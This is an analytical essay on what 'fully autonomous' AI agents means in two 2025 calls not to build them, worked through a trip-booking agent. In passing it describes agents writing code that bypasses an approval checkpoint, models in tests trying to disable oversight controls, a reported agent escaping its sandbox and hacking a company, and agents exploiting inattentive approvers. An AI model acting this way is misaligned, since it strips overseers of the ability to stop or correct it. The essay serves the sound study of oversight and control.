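# What counts as a fully autonomous AI agent in calls not to build one

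## What the calls ask for and why the definition matters

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can search the web, fill in forms, send messages and run programs until it finishes the task or gives up. Companies began to market such systems heavily at the end of 2024, and people almost immediately began arguing over how much autonomy to allow them. In February 2025, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. In July 2025, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues argued against full autonomy for AI in general in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*.

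The two groups mean different things by "fully autonomous". The first bases its meaning on the code an agent writes, and the second on the goals the agent sets and the absence of human oversight. Other people use the phrase for an agent that works without human involvement, or for one that nobody can stop, and some doubt that a machine could ever be fully autonomous. What the calls would forbid depends on the meaning, and the differences are easiest to see in a working agent.

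### How an agent books a trip

Suppose a traveller in Oslo asks an agent to get them to Lisbon for a conference on 4 May and home again on the 7th, for under €600.

The model at the centre of the agent is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot reach an airline by itself, so it relies on a layer of ordinary software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this software the harness. The harness passes the traveller's request to the model, together with a list of the agent's tools: searching for flights, reading the calendar, opening a web page and paying by card. The model writes a request to use one of them, such as a flight search for the evening of 3 May. The harness runs the search and returns the results as text, which the model uses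 to write its next request.

Reid and colleagues describe the cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat, and they do not count a system without it as an AI agent. Simon Willison, a software developer who collects definitions of "agent" on his weblog, settled on much the same definition in 2025: a language model calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Reid and colleagues point out that self-driving cars and chess engines have such loops too, so a language model is not essential to the idea. A language model adds generality, so the same agent that books the trip could be asked to sort out a tax form.

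The loop lets the agent change its plan in response to results. If the direct flight costs €700, the agent can look for a flight the day before or a connection through Frankfurt, even though no programmer wrote an instruction for that case. The trip is the agent's final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. Finding the conference address and comparing fares are subgoals, which it adopts because they help with the trip. The traveller set the final goal but will probably never hear about most of the subgoals.

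Permissions are separate from tools. The agent may have a tool for paying by card while the harness holds every payment until the traveller approves it. Reid and colleagues call such a point an approval checkpoint. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in early 2025, worked roughly this way. Willison noted that the demonstration version kept asking users to confirm before continuing, and that OpenAI's staff used a "take control" option to type the credit card details themselves.

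### What the two groups want left unbuilt

The February call comes from inside the AI industry. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli wrote it at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes a software library for building agents. Mitchell had earlier founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI group, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*.

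Mitchell and colleagues argue against building systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", because complete freedom to write and run code brings the potential to override human control. A month earlier, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) had made the same recommendation for a general audience. It warned that an agent given access to someone's bank account to buy things for them could also drain the account, a risk that applies to the trip-booking agent.

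To support their call, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product marketing, research, industry surveys and news articles. They sorted these under fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each value is affected as an agent moves up a five-level scale with full autonomy at the top. They argue that efficiency and assistance may improve as autonomy grows, while safety, security and privacy get worse. They conclude that risks increase as users cede more control, and that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. They base this on plausible mechanisms and reported cases, and did not test agents at different levels to measure how often things went wrong.

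They accept semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, as an alternative to full autonomy, but say the balance of benefits and risks depends on the system's degree of autonomy, the complexity of its tasks and the way people are involved. They ask developers and users to adopt clear levels of autonomy, and they want research on reliable override systems and on ways to verify that an agent stays within its operating limits. Even if someone builds artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human-level abilities, they think humans should keep some control over it. As a historical example, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the mistake.

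The July call comes from six members of the machine learning group at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. Adewumi and colleagues stress that they oppose only *fully* autonomous AI, which they define as a system that can develop its own objectives and operates without responsible human oversight. Developing objectives is the highest of three levels of autonomy they take from the computer scientist Bernard Zeigler.

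The second part is important because Adewumi and colleagues ask for oversight of autonomous AI, especially at the highest level, rather than asking developers to avoid that level altogether. They accept autonomous AI under responsible human oversight, apparently including AI that forms its own objectives. They leave the form of oversight to developers and other stakeholders in each field because they think no single approach would suit every use. That is sensible as engineering advice, but it means two companies could supervise the same system very differently and both say they had complied.

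They offer twelve arguments, from existential threat to job losses, and reject a time limit after which full autonomy would become acceptable because, they say, some of the arguments will always apply. The appendix of fifteen recent cases is weaker support than its length suggests, because most of the cases are real problems with AI but have little to do with a system that sets its own objectives. It mixes research on deceptive models with a hacked vacuum cleaner, a court case over a lawyer's use of ChatGPT and layoffs at Microsoft. The main text cites more relevant evidence from tests in which leading models, strongly nudged towards a goal, tried to disable the controls meant to oversee them.

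### Four questions about one agent

The trip-booking agent is clearly acceptable under both calls because it has a fixed list of tools and pauses before each payment. Several quite different kinds of small change would make its status less clear.

So far a developer has supplied every tool, but a model can also write its own actions. If the traveller also needs a train from Lisbon to Porto and there is no tool for the railway's timetable, the model could write a short program that fetches it, and the harness could run that program. The developer has never seen this program and may not have imagined it. Coding agents work this way. Willison defines them as agents that can both write and execute code, and they were popular products by March 2026.

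The same agent, with the same model and tools, could book a trip with more or less involvement from the traveller. The traveller might choose the flight, approve the hotel and type in the card number, or might go to bed and read a summary in the morning. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a framework published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades agents by the role left to the user and treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities.

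It also matters who could stop the agent, because a traveller who is asleep takes no part in the booking but could still wake up and cancel it. Suppose the agent mistakenly starts reserving rooms in Lisbon, Ohio. The traveller may have a stop button on their phone, the company that runs the model could cut off access to it, and the bank could block the card. But these measures may all fail to work in time, or the agent may have found a way round them.

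The last question is who chose the goal. Here the traveller did, by asking for a trip. A different agent might read the traveller's inbox, find the invitation and book the journey without being asked. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a system that monitors a refrigerator and buys whatever is running low without the owner's knowledge. It is hard to say whether such a system has chosen a goal or is only serving one that its designer built in. The word "autonomy" does not help, because engineers and philosophers use it differently. According to the University of Queensland's law school, engineers use it to mean sensing an environment and acting in pursuit of certain goals, without implying that the system defines those goals. Philosophers use it in a sense closer to its Greek roots, "self" and "law", and by that standard even people can fall short, for instance a patient who makes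 a medical decision under duress.

The answers vary independently. An agent can write its own timetable program while the traveller approves every purchase. It can use nothing but the developer's tools and still run all night unattended. It can run unattended and stop at one tap of a button, and it can do any of this in the service of a goal that someone else gave it. Each question therefore yields its own test of full autonomy:

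- The code criterion: an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and executes new code or, in the stricter wording, does so beyond predefined constraints, meaning limits fixed before the run on what its code may reach or do.
- The involvement criterion: an agent is fully autonomous if it runs without a person taking part in its decisions.
- The override criterion: an agent is fully autonomous if no human is able to stop or correct it.
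- The goal criterion: an agent is fully autonomous if it sets or changes its own goals.

Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy by the code criterion, but they fear the situation described by the override criterion. Adewumi and colleagues start from the goal criterion and add the absence of oversight, which could mean that nobody takes part, that nobody could step in, or both. Other calls set different limits. For example, more than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on weapons beyond meaningful human control.

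### Definitions that catch too much or too little

Judged by its authors' own aims, a definition is over-inclusive if it covers systems they accept and under-inclusive if it omits systems they fear. Someone who thinks Mitchell and colleagues worry too much about agents disagrees with them but has not yet found a fault in their definition.

It is easy to define "agent" too broadly. A textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, which Willison quotes, counts worms, thermostats, companies and countries as agents. That definition does no harm in a textbook, where the aim is to find what such things have in common, but it would make a prohibition unworkable because the ban would cover thermostats and companies.

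Something like this has already happened to the February call, by accident. Mitchell and colleagues define an AI agent of *any* kind as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning it can plan to suit the situation when it cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, a write-up of a conversation about the call, gives this as the definition of a *fully autonomous* agent. The trip-booking agent meets that definition just by looking for a cheaper connection through Frankfurt. On that reading, nobody should develop any AI agents, including the semi-autonomous ones the call recommends.

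The July call provides an example of the opposite fault. At the second of its three levels, a system adapts to changes in its environment but does not develop its own objectives. Adewumi and colleagues write that lethal autonomous weapons at this level, without responsible human oversight, are already enough to pose an existential threat. Yet by their own definition, such a weapon is not fully autonomous. Their broader demand for oversight does cover it, but a legislator who copied only the definition into a statute would leave the weapon legal.

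Many claims about AI are useful even when the boundary between categories is blurred. "Risk rises with autonomy", for example, describes a trend, so it holds even if a few systems are hard to classify. Advice to add a safeguard can also be fairly imprecise, because applying it to a harmless agent by mistake only adds an unnecessary confirmation button. A call not to build something needs a clearer boundary, because developers have to be able to tell whether it covers a particular system. If it does, forgoing that system means losing all of it, including whatever good it would have done. Both groups recognize this loss, since they grant that autonomous systems have benefits. Developers who find an ordinary product on the list also have an excuse to ignore the rest of it. If the definition misses a dangerous system, the call can make matters worse than silence would, because whatever it leaves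 out looks permitted, especially when it also describes acceptable alternatives.

Fixing a definition that is too narrow often makes it too broad, and vice versa. Adewumi and colleagues count a system as fully autonomous only if it sets its own objectives *and* lacks responsible oversight. Their definition therefore excludes a supervised system that sets its own goals, as they intend, but it also excludes the unsupervised weapon, which doesn't set its own. Replacing "and" with "or" would include the weapon, but also every other system without responsible oversight, however limited its abilities, and perhaps the trip-booking agent while its owner is asleep.

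## Agents that write and run their own code

Mitchell and colleagues use a five-level scale on which agents at the top level write and run new code. Agents at every lower level rely on code that a developer has written. The scale is adapted from a December 2024 blog post in which Aymeric Roucher, Merve Noyan and Thomas Wolf introduced smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents. The post was for programmers, which probably explains why each level comes with a line of example code.

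### The five levels

| Level | Example code | People control | The system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | How functions are done | When |
| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | What functions are done | How |
| Multi-step agent | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | What functions exist | Which to do, when and how |
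| Fully autonomous agent | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | Nothing | Everything |

A function is a named piece of a program that does one job, such as searching for flights. A simple processor only prints what the model writes. If the traveller asks how to get from Lisbon airport to the city centre, an answer appears on the screen, and nothing else happens unless the traveller acts on it.

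A router lets the model choose between two paths that a programmer has written, but the model has no influence on what happens along the path it chooses. An airline could use a router to sort incoming messages into complaints and new bookings.

With a tool call, the model names a function and fills in the details, such as Oslo, Lisbon and the evening of 3 May. The division of control in this row is a little puzzling, because people are supposed to control what functions are done, yet the example code lets the model choose the tool. In an earlier and clearer version of the table, from Hugging Face's January 2025 post, the developer controls which functions are possible and when they run, and the system controls how.

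A multi-step agent adds the loop, in which the program keeps taking steps until the model judges that it should stop. The trip-booking agent is at this level as long as it has only the tools its developer provided. Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, a page of the smolagents documentation, illustrates the appeal of this level with a surfing company's customer who has forgotten their passport, may arrive on Wednesday instead of Monday, and asks about surfing on Tuesday morning with cancellation insurance. No programmer would have prepared a path for that request, but an agent could work out an answer from weather forecasts, travel distances and the staff's availability.

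At the top level, the program gives the user's request to a model, the model writes a new program, and the computer runs it. Mitchell and colleagues list the system as solely in control at this level. In the January table, the developer still defined the "high-level functions". Within a month, the row no longer listed any human control, although the example code had hardly changed.

Taken literally, the top row would count even a spreadsheet assistant that writes one short program to add up a column, runs it and stops as a fully autonomous agent, because the row's example has no loop. Reid and colleagues require a loop, so they would not call this assistant an agent. At the top level, the developer writes less code but the user types the same request as before, although Mitchell and colleagues say that both user input and developer code decrease at higher levels.

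Hugging Face has a similar row at the top of its own scale in the current smolagents documentation. It calls these systems "code agents", says they can define their own tools or start other agents, and grades them the same as a workflow that can start another workflow. It presents them as a product feature, and the table does not contain the words "fully autonomous".

### Four descriptions of full autonomy

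Mitchell and colleagues describe full autonomy differently outside their table. When they state what developers should avoid building, they specify code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". In a passage on autonomous weapons, they describe full autonomy as the condition "where all human control is ceded". The same group's *Why handing over total control to AI agents would be a huge mistake* (2025), in MIT Technology Review, adds that a fully autonomous agent can act without the user asking for anything.

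A coding agent that a user supervises meets the description in the table. It does not meet the description about constraints if the developer has fixed what its code may access, and it falls far short of the one about ceding all control because the user can close the program.

Full autonomy is different from acting without a request. The table's example of a fully autonomous agent begins with `user_request`, so somebody asked it to do something. Many simple devices, however, act without being asked. Mitchell and colleagues count smart thermostats that learn a household's habits as proactive AI agents, and presumably don't object to people having them.

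The wording about constraints is the best candidate for the official definition, since it appears in the recommendation itself. But when Mitchell and colleagues discuss security, they call an agent that can create and execute new code "a fully autonomous agent" without mentioning constraints.

### Why code might mark a boundary

Their best reason for drawing the line at code also comes from that discussion of security. They argue that at the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can access and can therefore build in protection, for example by blocking communication with third parties. An agent that creates its own code can cause breaches that the developers did not foresee.

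The trip-booking agent shows why this control is useful. Suppose it has only four tools, which search for flights, read the calendar, open a web page and pay by card. If it uses five tools in a row, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, and if it uses ten there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. A reviewer can rule out some actions in all of these sequences by reading just the four functions. If none of the tools can delete a file on the traveller's computer, no sequence of them can either, however long it is.

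Some dangers arise only from combinations of steps. The agent might read the calendar and then open a web address with the traveller's appointments written into it, which would reveal them to whoever runs the site. Of the 1,024 sequences of five steps, 376 have the agent reading the calendar and later opening a web page. (Of the other 648, the agent never reads the calendar in 243, and reads it but opens no web page afterwards in 405.) The developer can still prevent all 376 by having the harness block web pages after the agent has read the calendar, though this would inconvenience the traveller.

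These figures exclude the details that the model fills in, such as a web address. An address can be almost any string of characters, so even four tools allow a practically endless variety of actions. But each action still goes through a function that a developer wrote and a reviewer can read.

Suppose the agent instead writes a short program at each step. The programs it could write are too many to list, and they can do very different things. One might fetch the train times to Porto, while another might delete the traveller's photographs or start a second copy of the agent. The developer hasn't written functions for these actions, so the reviewer has no code to read in advance, and the agent's limits depend on what the computer permits.

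Hugging Face cites the generality of code as a reason to prefer it for writing an agent's actions. The usual alternative is for the model to write each action as a small structured record in JSON format, with the name of a tool and the inputs to give it. According to the smolagents documentation, code can express anything a computer can do, and it lets the model combine actions and reuse them later.

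The harness could inspect each program before running it, but Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no general method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will ever do a particular thing, such as send a message. The harness could reject every program it cannot verify, but it would then reject many harmless ones.

An agent that can write and run its own code does differ from one limited to a fixed list of tools. It is less clear that this difference justifies such a sharp line, even on Mitchell and colleagues' own account. In an appendix on how each risk changes from level to level, they write that "complex interaction risks become impossible to predict or prevent" already with multi-step agents. They accept some agents of this kind, so unpredictability cannot be what makes the next level unacceptable.

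### From free code to loss of control

Mitchell and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that complete freedom to create and execute code brings the potential to override human control. The January post has an even stronger version, in which the agent would be able to override *all* human control. The argument isn't spelled out in either text, but it presumably starts from the fact that people control an agent mostly through software, such as permission settings, activity logs and the stop button in an app. Because programs can change other programs, an agent that can write any program can write one that disables those controls.

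Writing a program is not enough to make it work. The trip-booking agent might write a program to switch off the bank's fraud checks, but it would have no effect, because the bank's computers don't accept commands from the traveller's laptop. To change controls on another machine, the agent would need a stolen password or a flaw in that machine's defences. Permission to write code doesn't determine whether the agent could find one, which depends on the model's skill, or whether it would try, which depends on the model's behaviour.

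Whether "complete freedom" gives an agent the potential to override human control therefore depends on what the phrase means. The freedom to write anything in a general programming language does not by itself give an agent that potential. An agent whose code can reach and change everything, including the controls, has it almost by definition, but very few agents have complete freedom in that sense.

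Mitchell and colleagues make a better argument in their discussion of safety, where they point out that guardrails keep the limited scope people gave them, while an agent can go on creating processes outside that scope. Developers write safeguards for the actions they anticipate. Suppose the harness holds every use of the payment tool until the traveller approves it, and the traveller's card number is in a file on the same computer. An agent that can run any code it writes could write a program that fills in the payment form on the hotel's website, without triggering the approval checkpoint. The agent may do this because it is the quickest way to finish the booking, without trying to escape anyone's control.

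This account of how one safeguard fails seems right to me, but that failure is much less than overriding human control in general, because the traveller could still cancel the hotel or block the card.

### Coding agents in ordinary use

The description in the table fits products that many people use at work, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A writer for the London Review of Books notes that it tests the code it writes and can fix bugs without oversight. The writer asked it to find a version of an old Star Trek computer game that would run on a laptop. Network restrictions prevented it from downloading the original, so it wrote 861 lines of Python that reproduced the 1972 game and ran immediately. Because Claude Code creates and executes new code, it counts as a fully autonomous agent under the table's definition, even when the task is to reproduce an old game.

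Hugging Face also distributes such agents. Its smolagents library offers one type that writes its tool calls in Python and another that writes them in JSON, and the 2026 documentation lists the Python type as the default. The default agent therefore matches the top row of a table published by researchers at the same company. Those researchers thank Roucher, who helped introduce the library, and others for significant contributions to their paper.

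The two types also show that the difference can be superficial. Suppose the trip-booking agent looks for a flight by writing `search_flights("Oslo", "Lisbon")` in Python, and the developer has set up the harness so that programs can only call the four tools. Strictly speaking, the agent has written new code and the computer has run it. If the developer switches to JSON, the agent drops from the fifth level to the fourth, although it can still do exactly the same things.

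Another objection draws on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which separates an agent's autonomy from its capabilities. On that view, writing code is a capability, and the developer still has to decide how much to involve the user. The harness could show the traveller each program and wait for approval before running it. The agent would still fit the top row's description, but it would be odd to say that the system alone was in control.

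Such approval may give the user little control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They say that developers leave oversight almost entirely to users without giving them the means to do it well, and that long use of automated systems wears down the skills it requires. A traveller who cannot read Python has little control over a forty-line timetable program, even if the agent asks for approval before running it. But the same doubt about the user's control applies to an agent that asks for approval of JSON tool calls.

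The table's wording is therefore too broad, unless Mitchell and colleagues want to rule out ordinary coding agents. Under the stricter wording, many of these agents may not count as fully autonomous. Developers often run an agent's code in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. The network restrictions in the Star Trek example are a similar constraint. An agent can write any code in a sandbox without going beyond predefined constraints, as long as the sandbox contains the code's effects.

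The February call forbids nothing on the market if every product has boundaries and any boundary is enough to exempt it. JetBrains' *What Are Autonomous AI Agents?*, a guide from a company that makes tools for programmers, describes autonomy as "never unlimited" because autonomous agents are designed to work inside defined boundaries.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025 and runs on the user's computer, is the most obvious candidate for an exception. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it acts without waiting for a prompt and is most useful with complete access to the user's digital life, including the inbox and the ability to run programs. If a user grants all of this and lets the agent write the programs it runs, the agent has few limits beyond those of the user's account. OpenClaw also fits the description in the MIT Technology Review article unusually well,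 because it acts without being asked.

### Dangerous agents without code

An agent can also do serious damage without writing any code. For example, an agent might have a single tool, which sends any amount of money from a company's account to any recipient. It chooses when to use the tool and how much to send, so it is a multi-step agent at most. Any sequence of five steps would be five transfers, and the first could empty the account. It is easy to check the list of tools in advance, but the check would only show that the list is dangerous.

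In early 2025 Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that make purchases autonomously. But in January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described organizations deploying AI systems that change code in live systems or carry out financial transactions without a human approving each action. The table would put the systems that change code at the top of the scale and could put those that carry out transactions a level lower, although it is hard to see why a company should fear the transaction systems less.

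An agent can cause harm without running code. In the opinion article *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, Voloshin (2026) imagines a small jewellery maker who tells an agent to increase the business's visibility. The agent negotiates deals with large retailers for far more jewellery than the maker can produce. It would need only email to do this. Voloshin recommends restricting what agents can access, which applies whether or not they run code.

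An agent that can use a computer's graphical interface is harder to classify. Mitchell and colleagues note that such an agent can act with the same level of control as a human user, and can delete files or use stored credit card details without setting off any warnings. A developer might list this access as one tool, "operate the computer", and the agent would still be classed at the fourth level. But it could then open a text editor, type a program and run it. So whether an agent can write and run code sometimes depends on what its tools give it access to.

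Both wordings therefore leave out some agents they should cover. Making the constraints stricter does not help, because an agent that never writes code cannot write code beyond its constraints.

### What the constraints have to limit

Every program is limited by at least the size of the computer's memory. If that counts as a constraint, no agent can go beyond its constraints. The January post suggests the opposite extreme. Its forbidden agents write code "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer", which sounds like a menu of permitted code. An agent that could only choose from a menu would just be calling tools, so on that reading nearly every real coding agent would be fully autonomous. The stricter wording has to mean something between these two extremes.

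The word "constraints" can be confusing here because people who build software with these agents use it in another sense. In *Constrain the Agent, Not the User*, Nadeau (2026) uses it to mean concrete requirements that an agent's work has to meet. Nadeau used agentic coding to build an emulator, a program that imitates other hardware, for a classic games console. The emulator had to reproduce three chips and the connection between them with exact timing, and Nadeau found that the right constraints made it possible to leave more of the work to the agent. These requirements help to show whether the code is correct, but they don't limit what the agent may access or change. An agent could meet every timing requirement and still delete the user's photographs.

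The constraints that matter to the call are limits on the effects an agent's code can have. For the Porto timetable, the developer could allow the agent's programs to connect only to the railway's website and save files only in one empty folder, and could keep the card details where the programs cannot read them. Payments would still go through the payment tool, with a ceiling of €600 for the whole trip. The ceiling is as important as the folder, because confining the code achieves little if it can call a payment tool with no limit. The operating system or the harness would also have to enforce these limits and keep the settings out of the agent's reach, because a prompt asking the agent to stay in its folder works only if the model follows it.

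A sandbox like this can still have a flaw, which exposes an ambiguity in the stricter wording. It could mean an agent that nobody has constrained, or one that can break through its constraints. *Rogue AI aren't science fiction anymore*, a report in The Verge, recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped its isolated testing environment during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, got onto the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Because that agent had a sandbox, it was fully autonomous only in the second sense, and its developers may have had no way of knowing that until it escaped.

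The second reading is closer to what Mitchell and colleagues fear, but it is much harder to follow. A sandbox that contains one model may not contain a more capable one, so a developer could turn an acceptable agent into a forbidden one just by updating the model. Under the first reading, developers can at least tell whether an agent is acceptable before it runs, by checking its limits.

### The best case for the criterion

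A defender of the code criterion should probably concede that an agent can be dangerous well before it writes code. The bank-transfer tool is dangerous, but the developer who added it knows it is there and can cap the amount it transfers. Free code is different because it can replace tools that the developer deliberately left out. For example, removing an agent's email tool achieves little if the agent has free code, an internet connection and the password to an email account, because it can write a program that sends email. A bank-transfer tool cannot undo other restrictions in this way, however large the sums it can move. Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard can, but mainly because it gives the agent another way to run code.

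The defender can also point out that Mitchell and colleagues never promised that every system below the top level would be safe. A company that gives an agent unlimited access to its bank account has made a bad decision about a semi-autonomous system, and a rule about payments would address that problem better than a definition of full autonomy.

This defence works best if the criterion is that an agent is fully autonomous when it can run code it has written and nothing outside that code limits what the code can reach. Mitchell and colleagues come close to stating this version. Most sandboxed coding agents would not count as fully autonomous under it. An OpenClaw installation with complete access to its owner's computer and accounts might well count, and so might a coding agent on a programmer's laptop with the sandbox and confirmations switched off. Developers could apply this test without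 guessing at a model's intentions.

But the test then no longer fits a call about what people should *develop*, because the same software can pass on one computer and fail on another, depending on the settings its owner chooses. The natural rule would instead be never to run such an agent without a sandbox. Developers could help by making the sandbox the default or hard to remove. But users can change open-source software such as OpenClaw, so the developer of an acceptable agent cannot prevent someone else from turning it into a fully autonomous one.

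Even then, "all human control is ceded" would be a poor description. If an agent has unrestricted access to its owner's laptop, the owner can still stop the agent by shutting the laptop down, unless it has already copied itself elsewhere.

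## Agents that act without human involvement or beyond human override

Someone can be able to shut the laptop down without taking part in the agent's decisions, as with the sleeping traveller. Discussions of full autonomy often treat "nobody takes part" as if it meant "nobody could step in". Mitchell and colleagues could mean either when they write of ceding all human control.

An agent can also involve a person in its decisions without letting that person override it. It might ask the traveller to choose between two hotels and respect the answer, but offer no way to call off the trip. This agent would be fully autonomous under the override criterion, provided that nobody else could stop or correct it either, but not under the involvement criterion.

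### The user as an observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, gives the most detailed account of autonomy as a lack of human involvement. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement. Roboticists similarly call a robot autonomous if it can work for a long time without a human operator.

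Each of their five levels is named after the user's role. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The request is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

- As an operator, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when asked.
- As a collaborator, the user shares out the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them.
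- As a consultant, the user comments on the agent's plan and findings but may have no direct way to take over.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
- As an observer, the user can read a log of the agent's activity and receives the finished report.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang call an agent at the observer level fully autonomous. It neither needs the user's involvement nor provides a means for it, so the user cannot give it new information or change its course. The only remaining control is an emergency off switch that ends all of the agent's activity. They list this switch as a requirement for the level, so an agent that nobody could switch off would not fit their description of full autonomy.

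The switch is a crude control because it can only end the whole job. If the traveller sees the agent looking for hotels in Lisbon, Ohio, they cannot tell it to try Portugal, and stopping it would also end a flight search that was going well.

Their June 2025 examples of this level are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. They think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, a much milder position than asking people not to build them. They think such an agent may be justified when it works in a closed environment, or when the material is so complex that a person's corrections would make the result worse.

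The definition concerns design, so an agent's level does not depend on what the user happens to do. If an agent is designed to ask the traveller to approve expensive fares, the traveller is an approver even if the agent never finds such a fare.

The autonomy test that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose doesn't quite match this definition. An evaluator first runs the agent on a task without help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a set score. An agent that reaches the score without help counts as fully autonomous. A trip-booking agent that needs no corrections could therefore get the top rating, even though it lets users correct it at any time.

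The word "user" also causes difficulty, because in their framework it means whoever makes the initial request, whether a human or another AI. Suppose a company's scheduling agent asks a booking agent to arrange a trip and approves each fare. The booking agent has an approver, so it is one level below the top. But no person has seen any of its decisions, so the involvement criterion, which is about people, would count it as fully autonomous.

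### The scale for self-driving cars

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt their levels of autonomy from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars. On that scale, a level 2 car combines several automated functions while the driver stays engaged. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under those conditions, and at level 5 it never needs one.

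A level 5 car differs from a level 4 car in where and when it can drive itself. People may still be able to stop a level 5 car; a level 5 taxi, for example, could have a stop button next to every seat.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and rate it on a scale from A.0 to A.5. An A.4 agent can do everything independently in certain circumstances, while its principal, the person or organization it acts for, maintains oversight for when those circumstances do not hold. An A.5 agent can perform all tasks "without oversight or control". They write that full autonomy entails the loss of the principal's control. They do not consider full autonomy a desirable goal unless the agent is robustly aligned, its effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are significantly limited.

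Whether A.5 entails a loss of control depends on how one reads it. An agent may be able to do everything without oversight while its principal still oversees it, just as a learner may be good enough to drive alone while the instructor still has a brake pedal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel probably mean that the oversight is gone, since they also say that higher autonomy requires less frequent and weaker oversight. But someone who knows the scale for cars could easily take A.5 to mean an agent that is merely very reliable.

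None of the four systems they rate reaches A.5. They put Waymo's driverless car at A.4 because it handles traffic by itself, although the company monitors it remotely and the car may ask for help in unusual cases. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both at A.3. Feng, McDonald and Zhang could name existing examples of full autonomy partly because their top level allows an off switch. On the stronger reading of A.5, an agent with a working off switch would not qualify.

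### Routine automation

Much harmless software runs unattended to save people's attention. Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe an agent that does large numbers of sums in the background of an application, with a calculator as its only tool. They count it as highly autonomous, although it can do very little. A company might also use agents to file invoices overnight or sort customers' emails into folders. If full autonomy means that no person takes part, a call not to build fully autonomous agents rules out all of these.

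*SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that make financial transactions, defines an autonomous financial agent partly as one that does not need a human to approve each transaction. Traditional trading bots don't need that approval either, but the definition leaves them out by requiring a large language model and independent planning, and by explicitly excluding programs that follow fixed rules. Acting without human approval therefore does not distinguish these agents from older software.

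The criterion at least exposes some exaggerated marketing. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed so-called investment agents in decentralized finance, where programs on a blockchain provide financial services, and found that the vast majority do not trade autonomously. TrueNorth, for example, suggests trades and can help carry them out, but only after the user approves.

The criterion also depends on how much human involvement is enough. Somebody started almost every agent, so if making the initial request counts as involvement, the criterion covers hardly any agents. If involvement requires approving every step, it covers nearly every useful agent. The trip-booking agent would fall between the two if the traveller approved its plan once in the evening and it then made forty smaller decisions overnight. *SoK* uses the individual transaction as its unit, which is sensible for payments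 but doesn't help with an agent that only reads and writes reports.

Approval may also give a person little control, as with the timetable program. Feng, McDonald and Zhang worry that a misaligned agent could take advantage of inattentive users. They compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that can do so after a user's simple approval, and conclude that the risks are similar. A ban based on the involvement criterion would forbid only the first agent, and its developer could comply by adding an approval button.

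A better rule would also depend on what the agent can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate this separately from autonomy and call it "efficacy". AlphaGo scores low because it acts only inside a simulated game, while Waymo's car scores high because its mistakes happen on real roads. A company could then let the invoice agent run unattended at night but require a person to watch an agent that controls machinery. This seems right, but the rule would then depend mostly on the likely damage and rather little on full autonomy.

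One practical advantage of the involvement criterion is that developers can apply it before anything has gone wrong, because they can usually tell from an agent's design whether it will stop and ask.

### Four conditions for stopping an agent

Overriding an agent takes more than a switch. Someone must have the right to intervene and the technical means to do it. They must also notice the problem in time, and the intervention has to work. Suppose again that the trip-booking agent starts reserving rooms in Lisbon, Ohio, this time in the middle of the night. Any one of the four conditions could fail while the other three hold:

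- **The right to intervene.** A technician at the company that hosts the agent sees the reservations and could end them with one command. But the company's contract forbids technicians to interfere with a customer's agent without permission, and the traveller is not answering the phone.
- **The means.** The traveller is awake and gets a message about every reservation. The agent would obey an instruction to stop, but the app has no stop button and the provider's helpline is closed until Monday.
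- **Noticing in time.** The app has a stop button that works perfectly, and the traveller sleeps until seven.
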